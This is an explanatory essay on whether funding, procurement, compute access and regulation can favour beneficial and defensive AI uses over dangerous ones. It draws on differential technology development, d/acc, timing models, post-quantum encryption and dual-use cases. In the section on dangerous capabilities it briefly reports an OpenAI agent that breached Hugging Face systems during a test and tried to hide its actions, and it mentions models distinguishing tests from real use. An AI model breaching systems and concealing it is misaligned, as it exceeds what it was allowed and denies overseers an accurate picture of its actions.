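# Steering AI by sector: can policy and funding favour beneficial and defensive uses over dangerous ones?

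## What steering AI by sector means

Steering AI by sector means using money, rules or access to speed up some uses of artificial intelligence relative to others. Governments, philanthropists and AI companies try this, mostly hoping to get more of the technology's benefits and less of its danger. For example, a funder with one grant to give might have to choose between a tool that reads mammograms (breast X-rays), a tutor for schoolchildren, and a program that finds flaws in software before an attacker does.

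Britain is paying for all three. The government has put £11 million into EDITH, a trial of AI in breast screening (UK government, *World leading AI trial to tackle breast cancer launched*). It is also offering up to eight organisations £300,000 each to build AI tutoring tools, which it hopes will reach as many as 450,000 disadvantaged pupils a year (UK government, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*). Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre has run weekly hackathons in which participants used the most advanced AI models to scan the state's public code for vulnerabilities (UK government, *When AI leaves the lab*).

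All three look worth having, but they affect the danger from AI differently. The mammogram reader saves lives by finding tumours sooner, but it probably has almost no effect on the likelihood of an engineered virus or a runaway AI system. The tutor also has little direct effect, though some of the money may go to a company that also trains powerful general models, since AI labs can bid alongside education firms. The flaw-finder could directly increase or reduce the danger, depending on whether it helps the people who break into software more than the people who repair it.

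### How one model becomes many products

Most of the AI that the public knows is general-purpose, meaning one model can write, translate, program and answer medical questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make such a model and turn it into products. They first collect and clean a very large body of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from billions or trillions of examples by adjusting the strengths of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At the end of pre-training, the model is still not specific to any sector.

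Developers may next adapt the model by training it further on a narrow dataset, such as a large collection of radiology images, or by rewarding it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can check. They then build a system around it, with an interface, content filters and perhaps access to the web or a database. Finally, they deploy the system, either directly to users or through a connection that lets another company build its own product with it. A hospital assistant, a maths tutor and a code scanner can all use the same base model.

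Costs vary widely along this chain. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, while some researchers have adapted highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger one. So a sector funder usually pays for the cheap later stages and accepts the general model as it is, including any abilities the funder did not ask for.

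Some products are instead built for a single task. Developers trained the AI in the EDITH trial on large numbers of mammograms to find cancer, according to the University of Warwick's *Participant Information Sheet* (2026). The tutoring programme looks closer to the general route, because officials are preparing benchmarks that will let them assess new models quickly. "AI for health" and "AI for education" can therefore relate to the underlying technology in very different ways, and so can two products within the same sector.

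Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and the industries that adopt it develop new inventions based on it. Electricity is the usual example. A better generator helped both hospitals and munitions factories, and an improvement to a base model spreads in much the same way. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) call AI a "general-purpose class of technologies" and stress that people can use it for both beneficial and detrimental ends. This breadth makes steering AI both attractive and difficult.

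### Dangerous capabilities and dual use

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to harm on a mass scale. The term covers help with biological attacks or cyberattacks, and abilities that would let an AI system escape human control.

Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI systems can supply details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. It is still hard to assess how much the difficulty of obtaining materials holds novices back. The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. Criminals and state-associated groups already use general-purpose systems in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little supervision) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities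 in real software.

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for this, though models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. That assessment is now partly out of date. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide its actions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Such a breach is much less serious than a permanent loss of control, but it draws on the same abilities.

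The definition leaves out much ordinary harm. An AI system that misses a tumour on a mammogram harms someone, as does an AI tutor that teaches a child incorrect chemistry. These product failures matter, but fixing them does not solve the mass-scale problem. The word "safe" is used for both. When the UK government promises safe tutoring tools, it means tools that are accurate, suit pupils' ages and protect their data, none of which reduces the risk of an engineered pandemic.

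Many dangerous capabilities are dual-use, meaning that people can use them for both beneficial and harmful ends. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers get, uses the example of automated penetration testing, in which software probes a computer system for ways in. Defenders can use the results to repair the system, while attackers can use them to break in. In biology, *Preparing for Launch*, an essay from the American think tank the Institute for Progress (IFP), pairs AI that could help design a deadly virus with AI that could improve the monitoring of pathogens.

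### The levers

Anyone who wants to favour one use of AI over another has a fairly short list of instruments.

- Grants pay for work before it has a buyer: ARIA, a British research funding agency, offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team for security-critical software that AI helps to verify, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*.
- Procurement makes the state the customer, as in the tutoring scheme, for which DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, a notice from Britain's technology ministry, provides up to eight identical research and development contracts.
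- Tax relief lowers the cost of a chosen activity and leaves firms to pick the projects.
- Regulation can ban a use, attach conditions to it, or clear a slow approval process out of its way.
- Access to computing power, free or at a subsidised price, lets favoured projects train and run models that they could not otherwise afford.
- Prizes pay for results, as in the AI Cyber Challenge of DARPA, the US military's research agency, where, as *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) recounts, teams used AI to find and patch flaws planted in open-source software.
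- Restricted release puts a powerful model in the hands of selected users only: OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, to vetted developers and US government partners.

Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for steering AI through computing power. Chips are physical objects that a government can count and withhold, and only a few firms can make the most advanced ones, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Policymakers could steer computing power towards public health, education or protection against attack. Sastry and colleagues also note that recipients need skilled staff to use the chips, and that the subsidy needs oversight because poorly supervised science funding in other fields has paid for unjustifiably risky research.

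Policy and funding can affect AI without steering it by sector. For example, Sastry and colleagues mention tax support for chipmakers as a way to speed up AI as a whole, but this support favours no sector over another.

The sums that governments and companies announce are also hard to compare. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Britain put £100 million into a new AI biosecurity laboratory and that OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million. The companies' share consists of credits and access to models. OpenAI's separate $1 billion commitment to cyber defence also consists of subsidised tools, training and technical support. A company sets the list price of its own credits, and a laboratory cannot use them to pay biologists, although this kind of support may be just what a defender needs.

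### Three aims that funders run together

Supporters of steering want at least three things from it, and an action that serves one of them may do nothing for the others.

The simplest aim of steering is to increase AI's benefits. Markets undersupply goods that everyone can share, and a charity or government can fill the gap. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announced more than $125 million in grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the AI company, partly for scientific datasets that no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to fund. If the grants work, patients will benefit because researchers will find treatments sooner.

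Reducing risk is a separate aim from promoting beneficial uses, and the two sometimes conflict. A company that withholds a powerful biology model from the public may make an attack less likely but also slow down honest researchers.

Steering AI by sector can mean changing the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose attackers get a tool for exploiting software flaws in June. If defenders get a tool for repairing those flaws in September rather than March, attackers have three months of easy targets, even though both tools exist by December either way. IFP argues that well-aimed interventions could change the order, because AI improves fastest where training data are plentiful and real-world bottlenecks are few, and funders can sometimes alter those conditions. This is the idea behind differential technology development, the attempt to bring risk-reducing technologies forward relative to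 risky ones.

IFP also objects that the original version of differential technology development covers only risks and so neglects the harm from delaying progress. The essay cites a list of achievable medical technologies, including malaria vaccines and tuberculosis vaccines for adults, that would together save around 3.6 million lives a year. That is a strong reason to fund the vaccines, but it doesn't suggest that funding them makes AI less dangerous.

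Real budgets combine these aims. The OpenAI Foundation has initially committed $25 billion to two programmes, one for curing diseases and one for "AI resilience", and describes the resilience work as "maximizing AI's benefits and minimizing its risks". In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the foundation's chair, Taylor, lists Alzheimer's disease, public health data and neglected high-mortality diseases under the medical programme, and the effects of AI on children, biosecurity and the safety of AI models under resilience. Taylor expected the foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across these programmes and work on jobs and communities. Neither total shows how much will go towards preventing mass harm. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* has a similar mix of goals on a smaller scale, from shorter hospital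 waiting lists to stronger cyber and national security. Such a fund could meet all its waiting-list targets without affecting risk.

### Defensive uses and the defence sector

In the debate about steering AI, a "defensive" technology is one that helps people prevent, detect or recover from an attack or an outbreak. Examples include vaccines and systems that spot new pathogens or repair code. IFP uses the word in this sense, following Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who in 2023 called for a broad research programme on protective technologies that would avoid centralised control.

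Defensive uses are distinct from the defence sector, meaning the armed forces and their suppliers. Software that picks targets for a drone belongs to that sector, but it protects people in the sense above only indirectly, by deterrence, if at all. OpenAI's cyber programme is entirely defensive, yet The Straits Times reported that it starts with American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits, none of them military.

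The categories overlap. DARPA is a military agency, but its contest paid people to repair open-source code that civilians rely on. Labels such as "national security" are even less precise. The UK government's preview of a speech by its security minister, Dan Jarvis, said he would ask AI companies to help build systems that find and fix weaknesses in critical networks on their own. That work is protective, but a national security budget could also pay for ways to break into someone else's network. What a tool does and who can get it are better criteria than which department pays for it.

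### The argument in six premises

The argument that steering AI by sector can reduce danger is a chain of six claims, which the following sections test in turn.

1. Uses of AI differ in risk, and it is possible to separate them.
2. Someone can tell in advance which uses are which.
3. Money and rules change the direction of AI development, beyond what would have happened anyway.
4. The gain arrives in time to matter, and neither markets nor general AI progress washes it out.
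5. The favoured work does not advance the danger as much as it advances the protection.
6. People adopt the favoured tools, and the tools work.

The case needs all six premises to hold, at least to some degree. If, for illustration, each had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all six held would be about 26%. A funder who only wants better medicine has an easier task, because they don't have to show that the funding makes AI less dangerous. The money must still produce something new that doctors use.

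The flaw-finder has to pass every test. Its developers must be able to supply a good tool for fixing flaws without supplying an equally good one for exploiting them, and the funder must be able to see this before awarding the grant. The grant must pay for something that software companies would not have built for themselves by about the same date. Any head start must last long enough for defenders to use it, even though next year's general model may do the same job without special funding. Attackers must not learn as much from the research as defenders do. Finally, a water company has to install the tool, run it, and fix the flaws it finds.

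## Changing the order in which technologies arrive

A grant for the flaw-finder is partly a bet that defenders will be repairing code before attackers have a tool of similar power. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, suggests that the first people to make this kind of bet may have been the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and helped threatened cities defend themselves.

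The modern version of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) argues that if a technology is feasible and would make a lot of money, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned. A ban that is sometimes broken may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, but a single violation could be fatal with microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild. People can still influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biology, for example, vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors should come before biological weapons spread.

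Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up also included surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), on the grounds that a superintelligence could help with many other dangers. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suspects that few people would still count work on superintelligence as risk-reducing, and wonders whether the label just depends on which danger people are talking about. Bostrom, who named differential technological development, has also shifted emphasis. The 2014 book *Superintelligence* urged careful safety work before any rush to advanced AI, while a 2026 working paper makes a mathematical case for cautious acceleration, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026). Grants officers should therefore expect some trouble deciding which technologies to favour.

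Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) narrowed the idea in *Differential technology development*. They start from one specific risk and look for technologies whose relative timing would reduce it. This matters for steering by sector because Bostrom's 2002 wording covers the mammogram reader, which is beneficial, but the narrower version leaves it out. They say the approach requires people to be able to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and they find that both are sometimes possible. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), renames the idea and reaches the same conclusion.

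Three kinds of technology can reduce a risk in this way. A safety technology makes the risky technology itself less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology protects people from the danger without changing its source, as a vaccine does with a virus. A substitute technology provides the same benefit with less risk, as clean energy does in place of fossil fuel. In AI, training a model to refuse to help with weapons is a safety technology, and the flaw-finder is a defensive one. A tool trained only on mammograms could be a substitute for a general model with abilities that the hospital doesn't need.

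Sandberg gives another example of how little a safety technology may achieve just by existing. Permissive action links are locks that reduce the risk of someone misusing a nuclear weapon. They date from the 1960s, but the armed forces resented them, were slow to use them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros for years.

### Why order may matter more than bans

Sandberg's case for changing the order in which technologies arrive draws on what Bostrom calls the technology completion conjecture: unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters followed a few centuries later. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century, and most of it had been built by 1991. If the conjecture is right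 and some future capabilities could end civilisation, banning them would only postpone the problem.

The order in which technologies arrive is much less fixed. Some inventions appear in several places at once because conditions are right for them, but others are known to be possible and go undeveloped until somebody invests in them. Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed contact with the Americas.

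The conjecture supports this conclusion less firmly than it seems to, because "eventually" could mean next year or five hundred years from now. A ban that holds for fifty years gives defenders fifty years to prepare. Delay is also one way of changing the order, and both Bostrom and Sandbrink's group include it. Nielsen objects to the 2002 argument on similar grounds, noting that house locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. According to Sandberg's survey, bans could work when a technology needed large and visible equipment, when few people wanted it, or when a single authority could decide on a ban and enforce it. A trained AI model fits none of these conditions well, though the chips used to train it fit the first.

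Another advantage of speeding things up is that fewer people have to agree. Some actions, such as publishing the recipe for a new pathogen, affect everyone even if only one party takes them. Suppose twenty well-meaning laboratories could publish the recipe, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, and it approaches certainty as the number of laboratories grows. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse.

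The same arithmetic helps beneficial projects. Sandberg points out that a protective technology can go ahead even if most funders misjudge it, because one willing funder is enough. If ten funders each have an 80% chance of wrongly rejecting a good vaccine project, the chance that at least one funds it is still 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89%.

That figure assumes the ten funders judge independently, which is doubtful if they read the same essays and consult the same advisers. A bigger problem is that nobody knows in advance whether a project will produce a real defence, so one enthusiastic funder can just as easily launch something that only looks like one. Even when a single funder gets a tool invented, it can't make a thousand water companies install it.

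### Judging a technology in advance

A lone funder's freedom to act is only as useful as the funder's foresight, and the record of such foresight is mixed. Sandberg's most striking example is stealth technology. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Officials told him the work had no significant military or economic value, and military censors saw no reason to block its publication. American engineers translated his book and used it in the US stealth bomber project.

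Sandberg thinks that foresight is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. For example, people could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones long before anyone built one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. By this standard, the military use of the stealth work should have been easy to foresee, since hiding from radar is clearly useful to an air force. The people who missed it were Cold War censors whose job was to look for such uses. The case is therefore evidence against those censors' judgement at least as much as against evaluation in general, and a wider set of reviewers might have caught the mistake. It is also a single case, chosen because it went wrong, so it doesn't show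 how often such judgements fail.

Sometimes people have the same facts and still disagree about whether a technology is defensive. Nielsen gives several examples. A missile shield looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be readier to strike first. Bostrom has warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals drastically alter the climate on their own, while others see geoengineering as protection against climate change. Even a vaccine could help an attacker whose own side has already taken it. Nielsen tends to think that vaccines are clearly protective on balance, but argues that funders should keep re-evaluating which technologies they label defensive, using independent assessments from diverse sources.

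Sandberg sums up the conditions under which the approach is likely to work:

- People can judge the technology correctly, which is easiest when its main effects are direct.
- Several evaluators could back it, so that one mistaken refusal doesn't kill it.
- Extra effort would speed it up. This is most likely for neglected or simple technologies and for those that build on an existing technical core, and being unglamorous is often a good sign.
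- Research policy can influence it, since grants can't produce everything.
- It reduces the target risk, ideally because it is simple, acts directly on the problem and becomes cheap enough to spread.
- Its developers can make the protective technology itself safe.

A tool that screens orders for synthetic DNA, to stop someone from buying the parts of a dangerous virus, does well on most of this list, while "AI for science" does badly. Sandberg warns that the approach works poorly for general-purpose technologies because their effects are unpredictable and often mixed. Using it for AI therefore means targeting particular applications and hoping they can be separated from the dangerous ones.

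### What a few months are worth

A small model helps to show what a change of order could achieve. Suppose that a danger arrives at time T<sub>d</sub> and an effective defence arrives later, at T<sub>s</sub>. Between them is a window of W = T<sub>s</sub> − T<sub>d</sub> years. While the window is open there is a constant yearly hazard h, which for small values is roughly the chance of a catastrophe in any one year. The probability of at least one catastrophe before the defence arrives is

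risk = 1 − exp(−hW)

where exp(−hW) is the chance of getting through the whole window unharmed. The numbers below are purely illustrative.

| Case | Yearly hazard | Window | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.1 | 2 years | 18.1% |
| Defence comes six months earlier | 0.1 | 1.5 years | 13.9% |
| The same work also brings the danger forward three months | 0.1 | 1.75 years | 16.1% |
| The same work also brings the danger forward six months | 0.1 | 2 years | 18.1% |
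| Dates unchanged, hazard halved | 0.05 | 2 years | 9.5% |

Getting the defence six months sooner cuts the risk by about four percentage points. If the research also helps attackers enough to bring the danger forward by three months, about half of that gain disappears. The research breaks even when it brings the danger forward by as much as the defence, whatever the size of the hazard. A funder who is very unsure how dangerous a technology is can therefore still decide whether a project helps if they know which side it speeds up more, although that may also be hard to know.

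In the last row, halving the hazard, perhaps by limiting who can use the dangerous tool, helps as much as bringing the defence forward by a full year. Funders and policymakers therefore have to weigh speeding up defence against other uses of the same money and political effort.

Real defences are imperfect, which the model does not account for. If the defence removes only 80% of the hazard, the risk over the first ten years after the danger arrives is 30.2%. Bringing the defence forward by six months reduces that risk to 27.4%, whereas making it 90% effective without changing the date reduces the risk to 24.4%. So a funder may reduce risk more by improving a mediocre tool than by rushing it out.

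The hazard would probably also rise during the window, as more people got hold of the dangerous tool. That makes the final months, which an earlier defence removes, more dangerous than average. If the defence would have arrived before the danger anyway, the model assigns no value to a longer head start. It also leaves out every benefit of a technology except protection, so it doesn't count the harm of delaying a useful medicine. Finally, T<sub>s</sub> has to be the date when people are using the defence. The date of its invention is easier to find out but matters much less.

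### Applying the idea within AI

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses the term "differential AI development" in its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) for differential technology development specific to AI. This includes speeding up particular applications and favouring safer paradigms, or basic ways of building AI.

One choice between paradigms is how to build an AI agent. Developers can put a language model inside ordinary software that gives it tools and organises its work, known as scaffolding, or they can train the whole agent end to end. Forethought considers scaffolded agents safer because they are naturally more transparent. A shift towards a safer paradigm could last a long time, since later developers build on whatever foundations are available. But it could also be very expensive, because well-funded companies often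 develop the dominant paradigms, and technical facts may partly determine which one wins. Promoting a paradigm may also speed up AI as a whole more than promoting a single application would.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) concentrates on applications and recommends three kinds: tools that help people see problems coming, such as forecasting systems; tools that help rivals negotiate and verify agreements; and tools for specific dangers, such as automated safety research or monitoring for pandemic pathogens. These categories cut across sectors like health and education. The tools aren't automatically safe, and Forethought notes that some coordination tools could help a small clique gain power and keep it.

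Funders can pay for such tools through grants, procurement and prizes. Forethought identifies four ways they could use the money. The most basic is to collect good examples of a task and build tests that score performance on it. An automatic score lets developers train a system quickly and gives them a clear target. Funders can also pay for scaffolding and further training that improve an existing model at one task. A third option is to influence who gets computing power, which will matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Lastly, funders can remove obstacles to adoption, for instance by improving the interface, building trust in the product, or developing the privacy technology that cautious users need before they adopt it.

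Speeding up the defensive use of AI that finds software flaws might mean collecting known flaws with working repairs, building software that lets a model run and check its own patches, reserving chips for scanning public infrastructure, and making a version simple enough for a small utility company to operate. A test that rewards only successful repairs probably helps defenders more than one that rewards finding flaws, because attackers have little use for repairs.

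Like Sandberg, Forethought prefers speeding up useful technologies to slowing down dangerous ones, partly because nobody needs permission to build something useful. It also expects less resistance, since almost everyone can support a better pathogen monitor, while an attempt to slow a technology meets opposition from the people who want it.

### Will the head start last?

An obvious objection is washout, meaning that these efforts may make no lasting difference. Commercial developers may already be pursuing the best opportunities, and if a charity pays for a tool, the companies that would have built it may build something else. If AI makes software development much cheaper, next year's developers may also be able to reproduce this year's expensive project in an afternoon. Forethought takes these worries seriously, along with the possibility that a change in the underlying technology could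 make a project irrelevant, as happened to an earlier generation of translation software when deep learning arrived.

Forethought concedes that nobody is likely to bring a key application forward by decades. It thinks the gain might be only weeks or months for products that are fashionable or obviously profitable, but many months or even years for applications that markets neglect or that people find hard to imagine. These estimates are judgements rather than measurements, but the contrast seems sensible.

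A temporary head start for defenders can still reduce risk if it overlaps with the period of danger. Suppose that a grant delivers a code-repair tool in March, and that a general model could do the same job by September without any grant. If attackers get their own tool in March, the grant protects defenders for six months when they would otherwise have been exposed. If the attackers' tool arrives only in November, the early defence makes no difference to the risk. A funder therefore needs some idea of when the danger will arrive, which is often the least certain part of the calculation.

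Forethought points out that when AI is improving quickly, small differences in time could mean major differences in capability. Defenders who are six months behind may therefore be using noticeably weaker models than well-equipped attackers, though how much this affects an attack or a repair will vary by task.

Forethought suggests several ways to reduce washout. Funders can choose applications with little commercial appeal, or work that AI will be slow to automate because it needs human input or experiments on biological timescales. They can aim for gains in the near future, which is easier to predict. They can also favour general assets, such as high-quality datasets, over scaffolding designed for one model. This suggests that scaffolding will lose its value soonest of the four levers, so it is worth funding mainly when a few months would matter a lot.

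### Buterin's d/acc and the problem of only one try

The best-known popular version of defensive acceleration adds a political condition. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls for "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration", covering physical, biological, cyber and information defence. Buterin insists on decentralisation partly because those who hold central power can be dangerous. The related label def/acc also emphasises defence but doesn't necessarily require decentralisation. A powerful biology model that a company gives only to vetted partners could therefore count as def/acc, but it fits d/acc badly because the company decides who gets protection.

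Buterin illustrates the aim with an imagined pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket air testers, and software updates let the testers detect the new virus within a day or so of it being sequenced. Buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, which is enough to stop the outbreak.

All of this takes time to build, and Buterin found that criticism the most compelling. AI safety researchers said the programme would be fine if strong AI were half a century away, but they thought artificial general intelligence might be only three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. Nearly two years have passed since Buterin reported that objection. Buterin is a leading advocate of acceleration, but accepted some restraint in response. Buterin's preferred measure was legal liability for harm, for the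 users and suppliers of AI and perhaps also for the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support having the capability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment, for example by building industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve them every week.

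A further objection is that superintelligence may allow only one try, a problem that more time for building defences may not solve. Engineers made cars safer by studying fatal crashes, and defenders against ordinary malware can learn from each attack. If the first superintelligent system permanently escaped human control, nobody would be able to apply the lesson. Bostrom made the general point in 2002 that we cannot wait for a visible demonstration of such a danger, because humanity might not recover from it.

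The timing model is different here because the hazard arrives all at once instead of year by year. Let p be the chance that the first such system causes a catastrophe if no reliable safety method is ready. The risk is then p multiplied by the chance that the method is late. Suppose that p is 20% and that the method is equally likely to arrive at any time from one year before the system to three years after it. The method then has a 75% chance of being late, so the risk is 15%. Bringing the method forward by six months reduces the risk to 12.5%. This reduction comes entirely from cases in which a method that would have been late by less than six months is ready in time.

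Differential development still has a role here. Sandberg thinks it applies very clearly to alignment research, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because powerful AI would probably be disastrous if it arrived before a method for making it safe. But the objection makes defences that improve through trial and error much less valuable, and it strengthens the case for delaying the dangerous technology. It's also hard to know whether a safety method works before the only test that counts, which is using it on powerful AI.

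### Encryption that resists quantum computers

Encryption is a real test of the theory because people foresaw the danger and designed the protection early. A quantum computer uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than an ordinary computer. A powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that now protects secrets online. Post-quantum cryptography is a family of algorithms designed to be secure against quantum computers, as defined in the US National Security Agency's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. Sandberg calls this work a clear example of differential technology development, and it meets the listed conditions unusually well. The danger follows from a defining feature of quantum computers, and the remedy acts directly on the problem and builds on existing technology.

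By late 2026 the replacement algorithms were ready for use, but migration was far from complete. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier that year moved the deadline for US federal systems from 2035 to 2030, and that Google has set a target of 2029. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged the owners and suppliers of those systems to move faster.

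Post-quantum encryption is being adopted faster for key exchange than for digital signatures. Key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key so that others can't read their messages, while digital signatures prove that a website is genuine or that a software update came from its maker. *Mind the Gap* (Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured one million public web endpoints between July 2025 and March 2026. It found that one hybrid approach dominates post-quantum adoption, that website authentication lags behind, and that adoption is uneven across sectors. According to Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, the research organisation MITRE found a similar split in products, with key exchange already shipping and signatures lagging. It makes some sense to do key exchange first, because spies can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them years later,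 once a capable quantum computer exists.

Many organisations are still preparing. *State of Crypto Agility 2026* (Ivezic, 2026) reports a Sectigo survey in which 38% of respondents said they had done a full quantum assessment, which is only a first step, and 4% said their certificate management was fully automated. Automation matters because replacing all of an organisation's certificates by hand is slow. Sectigo sells certificate management, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

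Early planning for post-quantum cryptography focused on the threat from quantum computers, but the latest push to adopt it followed discoveries by AI companies. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports that the companies told the US government about findings that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. US agencies said the advances were no immediate and widespread threat, but still asked industry to upgrade quickly.

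Separately, Anthropic published mathematical results on lattice problems, the basis of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards central to the US government's new encryption suite. Otto reports that the results weaken the mathematics behind both standards but don't break them in practice, and that Anthropic is now "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto presents the NSA's advice as following these results, while Kelley (2026), in *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, says the two are unrelated. AI research has begun to challenge both the older encryption and its replacements. The timing model doesn't account for a defence that loses some of its value before everyone has installed it.

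This makes it more important that organisations can replace one algorithm with another, which specialists call crypto-agility. Much of what the NSA is asking for serves the same purpose. Its list begins with finding out where an organisation uses cryptography, and includes setting up new certificate authorities, reissuing certificates and updating firmware. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) estimates that the full list will take months to years, partly because some steps can't begin until others have finished. US government buyers also have few products to choose from, since only 16 post-quantum implementations had the required federal certification as of September, and R Street Institute sees no sign that certification is speeding up. A government that wanted protection sooner would probably gain more from funding the people who certify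 products and replace old systems than from funding another algorithm. The lattice results are still a good reason to keep some alternatives in development.

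## Whether beneficial and dangerous AI can be told apart by sector

In the timing model, a project that brings the danger and the defence forward by the same amount leaves the risk unchanged. Anyone funding the flaw-finder therefore needs to know how much the work will help attackers, which may not be clear from the sector named on the grant application.

Favoured work can advance dangerous uses of AI through shared capabilities or shared inputs. Sometimes the skill that makes a product useful also makes it dangerous. A model that gets better at understanding code, for example, will probably get better at both repairing software and breaking into it. A harmless product may also bring a company revenue, data, skilled staff or investors that it can use for something else. Subscriptions to a popular AI maths tutor could help pay for a general model that gives advice on virology.

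A funder can check for shared capability by testing the model, but to check for shared inputs it has to look at who receives the money and what else they build. Even a small education firm that rents its model from an AI lab passes some of its income to the lab.

### Four cases, from easy to hard

An AI system that reads mammograms is the easiest case, because nothing it learned from breast images would help anyone make a weapon. The label "health" correctly suggests that the system is low-risk, but mostly by luck. A general chatbot that summarises patients' notes has the same label, but it keeps all the other abilities of its base model. A system's training data and range of possible outputs are better guides to its danger than its sector.

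But narrow models aren't always safe. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) distinguish the breadth of a system's abilities from their depth. Their example of a narrow but deep system is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They note that this kind of depth can help people discover treatments and also design harmful biological agents. The mammogram reader is safe because reading mammograms has no obvious dangerous use.

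AI tutors are harder to classify. A good one works out what a pupil believes, finds the explanation that will change the pupil's mind, and keeps the pupil interested for months. The same abilities would be useful to someone running a propaganda campaign aimed at voters. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments on influence, AI-generated content can be as effective as content written by people. But the idea that tutoring ability carries over to propaganda is an inference, and a model adapted to teach fractions may be no more persuasive about elections than the general model it is based on. The label "education" doesn't settle whether a system is beneficial or dangerous, and it would help more to know who writes its instructions, how many people it reaches and what it remembers about them.

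In drug design, the beneficial and dangerous uses are even closer. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues redirected a model that normally helps to design medicines to look for toxic molecules instead. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, the system produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity. The team withheld the operational details. Nobody made or tested any of the candidates, so the demonstration showed how easily people could redirect such a model, but not whether the new molecules would have worked.

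An AI model for designing drugs has to predict which molecules are poisonous to avoid them, and someone could use the same predictions to design a poison. Designers can't easily remove this danger, because the feature that creates it also protects patients. The label "medicine" is therefore misleading here. Better predictors of the danger would be who can use the model, what toxicity data it contains, and whether the user could obtain the ingredients and make the compound.

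The same is true of models for biology. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* gives the example of a model that designs antibodies against influenza but could be misused to help a virus attach to the cells it infects. But Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which only 23% of the highest-performing biological tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source. A single rule for all the top biology tools would have either restricted the roughly three-quarters without that potential or let the rest through as medical research.

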